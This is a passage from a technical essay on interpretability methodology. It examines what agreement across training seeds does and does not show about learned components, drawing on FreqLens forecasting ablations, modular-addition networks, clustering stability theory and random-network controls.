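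Similarly, the LSTM's embeddings varied so much within each remainder group that the differences between groups were lost. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's kappa from chance to 39 percent for modulo 10 and 85 percent for modulo 2.

Fu and colleagues also changed the training text to find out what the peaks and the readable remainders each depend on. The figures are for the transformer:

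| Change to the text | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Kappa, modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | yes | 77.2% |
| No number visible to any other | yes | 45.0% |
| Only two tokens visible at a time | yes | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced with a run of numbers from other texts | yes | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random from the overall counts | yes | chance |

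The last row is the most informative because that change removes all information about each number from the text except how common it is, and the peaks remain. Finding them in every model is therefore good evidence that the models learned how common each number is, but not that they can tell remainders apart. Fu and colleagues also probed eight existing pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and could read the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in all of them. Results for other moduli varied widely. Modulo 7, Llama-3-8B was at chance while DeepSeek-V3 reached 84.4 percent.

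When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition alone, agreement between seeds depended on how they split the numbers into tokens. In one setup, they split numbers of up to nine digits into three-digit chunks, so each chunk of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. Both seeds learned the same peaks and readable remainders, with either of two optimisers. In the other setup, each number had at most three digits and was a single token. No sum exceeded 999, so the same examples would be correct modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. Here the frequencies varied with the seed and the optimiser, and with one optimiser the model generalised under only one of the two seeds. Two seeds are few, but the results fit the symmetry argument. A modulus of 1,000 sets periods such as 2, 5 and 10 apart from the rest, whereas a prime modulus treats all frequencies alike and single-token addition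 imposes no modulus.

### Whether different frequencies mean different algorithms

Two networks that add modulo 113 with different frequencies can naturally be described as running one algorithm with different settings. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) was an early attempt to extend this description. It treated the method that Nanda and colleagues found as one case of a general algorithm for combining the elements of any mathematical group. Permutations are another case, but later researchers examined networks trained on them and concluded that those networks work differently.

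Researchers soon disagreed about how networks perform modular addition. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues reported two different circuits for it. The "clock" adds the two angles, as in the four steps above. The "pizza" averages the two points on the circle and works from the midpoint. Which circuit a network learned seemed to depend on whether its attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information between positions, was trainable or fixed.

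McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza networks use versions of one method. Their first tool is the multiplication symmetry, which lets them relabel each neuron's inputs so that its wave has frequency 1. Neurons from different networks can then be compared directly, and those from clock and pizza networks look alike.

Their second is an analogy with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. A number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder leaves a group of candidates, and only one number belongs to both groups. A prime modulus has no exact groups of this kind, but a wave still favours a group of candidates near its peaks, and several waves together single out one. In their model, with waves of equal strength, $m$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

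$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the modulus, $\rho$ the required probability of success, and $\delta$ the required lead as a share of the top score. For $n = 113$, a 95 percent chance of a 10 percent lead requires six randomly chosen frequencies. The five networks of Nanda and colleagues used three to five, which is nearly enough for a random choice to work. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough network with random phases can add modulo any odd prime using any prescribed non-zero frequencies.

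The best evidence for a common method is that McCracken and colleagues could replace neurons with fitted waves, in networks of one to four layers, and often keep perfect accuracy. Simple waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough in ordinary layered networks, while the later layers of transformers also needed waves in the sum $a+b$. The shared method is to take a few frequencies and combine waves that favour the right answer, a description so general that almost any successful network made of waves would fit it. It excludes memorisation but gives little detail about how a particular network combines its waves.

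Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the clock and the pizza more closely, using 703 networks trained on addition modulo 59. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. In both kinds of network, these pairs lay mostly where $a$ and $b$ were equal after relabelling. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the two kinds were 0.024 apart, whereas a plain network that adds the two embeddings was about 0.10 from the pizza and 0.12 from the clock. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

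A fourth design, which received the two embeddings side by side, clearly differed from the other three. Its neurons arranged the inputs on a torus, the surface of a ring, while the others flattened them into a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count all four as one family because the disc is a projection of the torus, but someone who wanted to predict which inputs activate a given neuron would have good reason to count two families.

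In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on addition modulo 31 from different starting weights had output scores that correlated at only 0.446. Different frequencies would explain this. If two networks use the same number of equally strong waves, the correlation between their scores equals the share of frequencies they have in common. That share is 0.5 for the two pairs in the modulo 7 table. If each network modulo 31 used seven of the 15 frequencies at random, two networks would share 47 percent of their frequencies on average. Both could get every answer right and still order their scores for the wrong answers differently.

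The study used this figure as a baseline. Networks trained with different learning rules correlated at 0.427 to 0.467, about as much as networks that differed only in their seed. Without the baseline, a correlation of 0.45 might have looked like evidence that different rules lead to different solutions.

### Choosing what to count as the same

A seed-stability test can compare runs at four levels. Each supports a different claim and needs its own check against chance:

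| Level | What to compare | What agreement supports | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single component | one frequency, within a tolerance | something the runs share fixes this frequency | chance matches and shared starting values |
| Set of components | all frequencies in each run | something the runs share fixes which frequencies occur, but not where in the network | sets so large that they include everything |
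| Type of pattern | for example, how sparse the spectrum is | this task and training method lead to periodic solutions | a design or analysis that produces waves from anything |
| Computation | the steps from input to output | the runs solve the task in the same way, at the stated level of detail | a description so broad that any successful network fits it |

Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. The modulo 113 transformers perform the same computation with different frequencies. The LSTM and the transformer have peaks at the same periods, but a linear probe can read the remainders from only one of them. Agreement is also possible at other levels, as when Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that did not reappear individually still shared subspaces.

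Before comparing runs, researchers should decide whether to test for stability in individual frequencies, sets of frequencies, or types of pattern. If they instead move from one level to the next until something matches, they will always find stability, because any two networks are alike under a loose enough description. The level should depend on the claim being tested. "Traffic has a 24-hour cycle" is a claim about one frequency, so a network that forecast well with other frequencies would not support it.

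Two of the levels are not very informative for FreqLens. Its periodic path consists of cosines by design, so the type of pattern is the same under every seed. Its 32 frequencies are so close together that whole sets would largely match by chance. The remaining levels are single frequencies, on which Chen and colleagues base their conclusion, and the computation, which they did not compare between runs.

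Comparing the models' computations would be most useful for the slow Traffic waves. Slow waves with very different periods look almost the same over a 96-hour window, so runs that learn different slow periods may still produce nearly the same slow curve. A researcher could test this by giving all five models the same windows, subtracting the daily and half-daily waves' contributions from each forecast, smoothing what remains, and correlating the results across models. If the correlations are high, the runs have learned the same slow movement in traffic, and only its period is undetermined.

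## Whether the model uses the component

Comparing the contributions of matched waves only makes sense if those waves affect the forecast, and a seed-stability test does not check this. All five runs of a model could learn a 24.6-hour wave and then ignore it. The test measures whether a component is reproducible. Three other claims often travel with that one, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | A reproducible component that lacks this support |
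|---|---|---|
| It reflects the data | it changes when the data change | the 160.0-hour Weather period, which equals the model's own limit |
| The model relies on it | the output or error changes when someone removes it | a wave that the model learns but never selects |
| It explains the model to a person | someone who knows about it can predict what the model does | the peak at period 10 in an LSTM's number embeddings, from which no linear probe could read the last digit |

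A model can also rely on a component that is not reproducible. The modular-addition networks, for example, relied on frequencies that changed from seed to seed.

FreqLens learns 32 waves but selects only 8 for its forecast, so a learned wave may go unused. Chen and colleagues list periods drawn from all 32 waves and do not report which were selected. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the 24.6-hour wave was used in any forecast.

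### What the Traffic ablations compare

Chen and colleagues trained several altered versions of FreqLens on Traffic, each under five seeds, and compared their errors:

| Version | Mean squared error | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.2681 | 0.0137 |
| Frequencies not learned | 0.2644 | 0.0052 |
| No selection step | 0.2636 | 0.0171 |
| No additive attribution | 0.2843 | 0.0118 |
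| No residual path | 3.1400 | 0.4982 |

The paper concludes that learning the frequencies provides interpretability but raises the error by less than 2 percent. The increase of 0.0037 is only about a quarter of the standard deviation between seeds, so there may be no real increase. A rough 95 percent interval for the change in error runs from a reduction of 0.013 to an increase of 0.020, so learning the frequencies lowers the error by about 5 percent at best.

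The model with fixed frequencies still has waves. The paper does not give the fixed values, but they are presumably those of the starting grid, which already includes waves with periods of 24.3 and 11.5 hours. The result is therefore evidence about whether training the frequencies helps, but it doesn't settle whether including a daily wave helps.

Fixing the frequencies at known periods made a much larger difference. The error fell to 0.1913, and for 192-hour forecasts it fell 42 percent, from 0.3368 to 0.1946. This suggests that the forecast depends on having the right periods, but a new penalty might also explain the improvement. This version replaced the penalty on the spacing of frequencies with one that pushes the features of different waves to be unrelated to one another. Dropping the spacing penalty cannot explain the improvement, because that penalty has no effect on fixed frequencies.

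Correcting the period from 24.6 hours to 24 probably accounts for little of the gain, since a 24.6-hour wave already captures about 97 percent of a daily wave over the input window. Testing another version with the new penalty and arbitrary fixed periods, such as 10, 17 and 31 hours, would show how much the right periods contribute.

The error of 3.14 without the residual path is strange. Chen and colleagues scale each series to a variance of 1 on the training data, so a model that always forecast the average would have an error of roughly 1. The periodic path on its own did about three times worse. They take this to confirm that the residual path is essential for non-periodic movement, but it also casts doubt on their reading of the periodic path's weight, $\alpha = 0.59$, as the share of the prediction that the waves explain. The weight multiplies the periodic path's output, whatever size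 that output has. If the periodic path gives 0 and the residual path gives 2.44, the forecast is

$$0.59 \times 0 + 0.41 \times 2.44 = 1.0$$

and all of it comes from the residual path.

The obvious missing test is a version of the model without the periodic path. If it forecast as well as the full model, the waves would be unnecessary, however stable their periods. Some indirect evidence suggests that the waves matter. Removing the additive attribution, which changes how the model uses the waves, raised the error by about two standard errors. The model also benefited from known periods, which it should not have done if it ignored its waves. On Weather, though, the error stayed between 0.0711 and 0.0726 whether the model selected 3 waves or 20, so it can evidently do without most of them.

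### Removing waves from the trained model

Chen and colleagues also removed the most important waves from trained models and measured how much the predictions changed. They report a "faithfulness score" as well, which they describe as the correlation between a wave's attributed importance and the effect of removing it. The Traffic results were:

| Waves removed | Change in prediction | Faithfulness score |
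|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000012 | 0.000012 |
| 3 | 0.00000046 | 0.000039 |
| 5 | 0.00000068 | 0.000051 |
| 8 | 0.00000145 | 0.000123 |

In these units, a series has a standard deviation of 1 and the typical forecast error is about 0.52. Removing eight waves changed the prediction by less than 1/300,000 of that error.

Chen and colleagues attribute the small changes to the normalised scale and to removing individual frequencies instead of the whole periodic path. Neither explanation works well. Normalisation sets the typical variation to 1, which does not make a change of a millionth look smaller than it is. The model selects eight waves by default, so removing the top eight should remove the periodic path's entire contribution.

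The result may have a more innocent explanation, because the paper does not define "change in prediction". If it is an average of signed changes, positive and negative changes could cancel. If it is a squared change, the typical change from removing eight waves would be about 0.0012, which is still tiny. Reporting the average absolute change would resolve the ambiguity.

The faithfulness scores are also puzzling. A correlation of 0.0001 is practically zero, although Chen and colleagues take the rise in the scores as a sign that the model correctly identifies several important frequencies. They consider the score more reliable than the raw change in prediction because a correlation does not depend on scale. But in all eight rows they report, four for each dataset, the score is 75 to 94 times that change. A true correlation would not normally follow the size of the change so closely, so the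 score looks like a rescaled version of the change.

### What an exact sum guarantees

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are smaller than theory predicts. They reply that the faithfulness of their attribution holds "by construction" and does not depend on the removal test. Their theorem says that the attribution satisfies four conditions:

1. Completeness: the contributions of the selected waves add up to the periodic path's forecast.
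2. Faithfulness: removing a wave changes that forecast by exactly its contribution.
3. Null frequency: a wave with no measured strength in the input contributes nothing.
4. Symmetry: two waves with the same measured strength and identical networks contribute equally.

The theorem is correct, and it makes the removal test harder to dismiss. If removing a wave takes away exactly its contribution and the forecast changes by a millionth, then either the contributions are about that small or the test did not measure what it was meant to. The four conditions hold in both cases, and would hold even if every contribution were zero.

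They also hold before training. An untrained FreqLens is still a sum of contributions, so its attributions would exactly measure how much its 24.3-hour wave contributes to the forecast, even though the forecast is worthless.

An exact sum assigns all of the periodic path's output to the waves and counts nothing twice. But nothing in the design requires the 96 future values that make up a 24.6-hour wave's contribution to oscillate with that period. They could form a trend instead. Anyone with the trained model could check by applying a Fourier transform to the contribution.

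It also doesn't settle how to divide credit between similar waves. In a 96-hour window, a wave with a 27.5-hour period can reproduce about half the variation of one with a 24.3-hour period, so their measured strengths overlap. Suppose the two waves together raise a forecast by 10 cars. They might be credited with 7 and 3 cars in one run, and 2 and 8 in another. Both attributions are exact, and each is the unique Shapley value for its run, but they explain the same forecast differently.

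### Stable clusters in data without clusters

Statisticians found earlier, in clustering, that a stable result may not be a true one. Clustering algorithms sort data points into groups without being told what the groups are. A common one, k-means, places $k$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The user has to choose $k$, and one popular method is to try several values and keep the one whose clusters vary least from sample to sample.

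In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that this method can fail badly. For an algorithm $A$ and a data distribution $P$, they measure

$$\text{stab}(A,P) = \limsup_{m\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\big[d_P(A(S_1), A(S_2))\big]$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent samples of $m$ points and $d_P$ is a distance between clusterings. It could be the probability that two random points share a cluster in one clustering but not in the other. Despite its name, a high value means disagreement, and the algorithm counts as stable when the value is 0.

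Suppose the algorithm minimises some objective and, given enough data, comes as close as we like to its lowest possible value. By the theorem, whether or not the data contain clusters, the algorithm is stable if the objective has a single best solution and every nearly optimal clustering is close to it. This is because, with enough data, the clusterings from both samples are nearly optimal, so both are close to the best solution and therefore to each other.

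Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters. But for any $k$, k-means has one best solution, which cuts the interval into $k$ equal parts, so every choice of $k$ is stable.

Instability can come from symmetry instead. Ben-David and colleagues consider points spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, with $k=3$. One interval has to be split, and either choice is equally good, giving centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14, so the result is unstable. If the right-hand interval has slightly more of the data, splitting it becomes the single best solution, and the three clusters are stable even though there are still only two groups.

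The analogy with trained networks holds when the loss, including any penalties, has a single best set of frequencies and training finds it. All seeds will then agree, whether or not the data contain a cycle. FreqLens's spacing penalty works like the interval example because it favours equal spacing regardless of the data. If no frequency fit the data better than any other, every run could settle on equal spacing.

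The analogy is limited because the theorem varies the data sample and assumes that the algorithm always finds the best solution. A seed test usually keeps the data fixed, and neural networks can stop at local minima. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), a review of this research, calls the conclusion that any $k$ is stable essentially an artefact of the idealised algorithm. Real k-means also gets stuck in local minima, so its random start can affect the result.

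Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, studied a case much closer to a seed test, with unlimited data and random starting centres. They took two bell-shaped groups on a line, the smaller holding a fifth of the data. With two centres and groups 7 standard deviations apart, a start with one centre near the middle of each group always led to the same kind of solution. With three centres and groups 14.5 standard deviations apart, two centres ended up sharing whichever group they started in. If the start is equally likely to put two centres in either group, two runs disagree about half the time, which shows that three centres are too many.

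This is a good argument for seed tests, but the starts must vary, because runs that all put the extra centre in the same group would agree on the wrong answer. Agreement also does not show that $k$ is right, because with fewer centres than groups, the runs may agree or disagree depending on details of the data.

von Luxburg distinguishes "jittering", small shifts of one solution, from "jumping" between different local optima. The FreqLens daily periods on Traffic jitter by about 0.1 hours, while the slow periods of 135.6 and 582.6 hours look more like jumps, though a nearly flat loss could also scatter them. The review also describes dividing the instability on real data by the instability on data with no clusters. Applied to periods, this would mean comparing the 0.1 hours with the spread across seeds on series without a daily cycle. If the two were similar, the small spread on Traffic would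 say little about traffic. von Luxburg notes that in practice this correction often changed nothing, but adds that nobody had studied it thoroughly.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

A learned component can also have a convincing description without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained models and of copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained word embeddings, some had random values throughout, and some used Pythia's original weights from before training.

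A separate language model then wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. To score the description, the researchers showed the model passages with certain words marked and asked whether those words activate the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

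In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred. The scores fell to near chance, which shows that the scoring method did not simply give everything a high score. A random network, by contrast, gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word. The description "responds to this word" may be accurate for such a feature, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

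The scores did not capture one difference between the features of trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, features in later layers still mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have found learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

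*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions, because they had tested many regions without correcting for chance. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any full analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its example is a language model with random weights, whose activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with whether the review is positive. This correlation disappears after correcting for the number of comparisons. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

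The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- estimation error, which includes variation between seeds and uncorrected multiple comparisons
- misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly
- non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well
- a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it

Seed tests address only part of estimation error. A stable period does not prove that the model uses it, and testing more seeds would not prove it either. The paper recommends comparing results with those from other networks, such as partly trained ones or ones in which only one block has random weights. These comparisons would help show which part of the network produces the period and when it appears during training.

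### Several explanations of one network

Even a single trained network may have many equally good explanations. For example, the function XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", with the same outputs but different intermediate steps.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including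 some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. These are toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

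Agreement between seeds doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. An analysis that always reports the smallest circuit, or the first it finds, may return the same explanation in every run while missing thousands of others that fit equally well. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because two runs may contain the same set of possible explanations and the analysis may have selected a different one from each. Repeating the analysis on one fixed network, with only the analysis's random choices varied, would help distinguish differences between the networks from differences in selection.

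Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model. But a claim to have found *the* algorithm needs more evidence than a perfect fit.

### What seed tests catch

Seed tests are still useful, because a failed test can overturn a claim with little work. If someone reports that training a certain model on certain data reveals a 135.6-hour cycle, and four other seeds do not produce it, the claim can cover only that one run, whatever the cause. Von Luxburg similarly argues that a completely unstable clustering solution should not be considered at all. For a set of modular-addition frequencies, a failed test rules out the claim that the task requires those particular frequencies, but not the claim that one network uses them.

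Seed tests can also reveal problems that descriptions don't, as they did when Gerasimov and colleagues used an untrained GPT-2 as a control. The two kinds of evidence are related, though. In the trained model, stable features had 4.5 times as many perfect description scores as unstable ones, and GPT-5 could predict with an accuracy of 0.88 whether a feature was stable from its description alone.

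In the same study, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and used them to start new autoencoders. After brief training, autoencoders started from the most reproducible features reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones, while those started from the least reproducible features did much worse. Reproducibility was a useful guide to importance in that study but not in modular addition, so researchers cannot assume that a reproducible component is important without removing it to check.

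### Removing the component, with and without retraining

An ablation test should use the same runs as the seed test. For a daily wave in FreqLens, it could go as follows:

1. In each run, find the wave that matches 24 hours and record how often the model selects it.
2. Replace its contribution with that contribution's average over the data, leaving everything else unchanged. Report the average absolute change in the forecast and the change in error on held-out data.
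3. Do the same for other selected waves with contributions of similar size, and then for the whole periodic path.
4. Train new models that cannot learn a daily wave, under the same seeds, and compare their error with that of the full models.

The second step, deleting a wave, must come after the selection, because otherwise the model may select a ninth wave in its place. Removing the whole periodic path checks the test itself, because the results should change noticeably if the path matters.

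Removing one component can also have little effect because others do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour. FreqLens adds the contributions together, so removing one wave cannot change the others, but two waves near 24 hours may share the daily pattern. Such waves are worth removing together as well as separately.

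Retraining without the component tests whether the model needs it or merely happens to use it. The new models should exclude all periods between 19.2 and 32 hours, because a wave with a nearby period could replace a single deleted wave. No single wave outside that range can capture more than about 5 percent of a daily wave in a 96-hour window. As a control, other models should exclude a different, equally wide band of frequencies that contains no harmonic of the day, such as periods from 8.2 to 9.9 hours.

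| After removal from the trained model | After retraining without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises | Error stays higher | the model relies on the wave and has no good substitute |
| Error rises | Error recovers | the trained model relies on the wave, but another part can learn its job |
| Little change | Little change | the model does not need the wave |
| Little change | Error rises | similar waves covered for the one removed, or the removal did not work |

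Traffic could still have a daily cycle even if the model recovers after retraining, because the residual path receives all 96 hours and could learn the daily pattern without any waves. A model without the periodic path, the version missing from the published ablations, would show how well the residual path can learn that pattern.

Five seeds are too few to detect small effects reliably. Given the spread that Chen and colleagues report for the full model, we would need about 17 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent change in error. Comparing the versions seed by seed could reduce that number if their errors rise and fall together.

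To test whether the wave explains the model to a person, a researcher has to check whether it helps that person predict the forecast. The researcher could tell a user that the 24.6-hour wave carries the daily pattern, then ask what will happen to the forecast if the daily part of the input moves two hours later and the rest stays the same. The wave's contribution should move by about two hours, and the other contributions should change little. If a trend changes instead, or the daily pattern moves through the residual path, "daily cycle" is the wrong label for the wave's role in the forecast, even if its period is 24 hours in every run.
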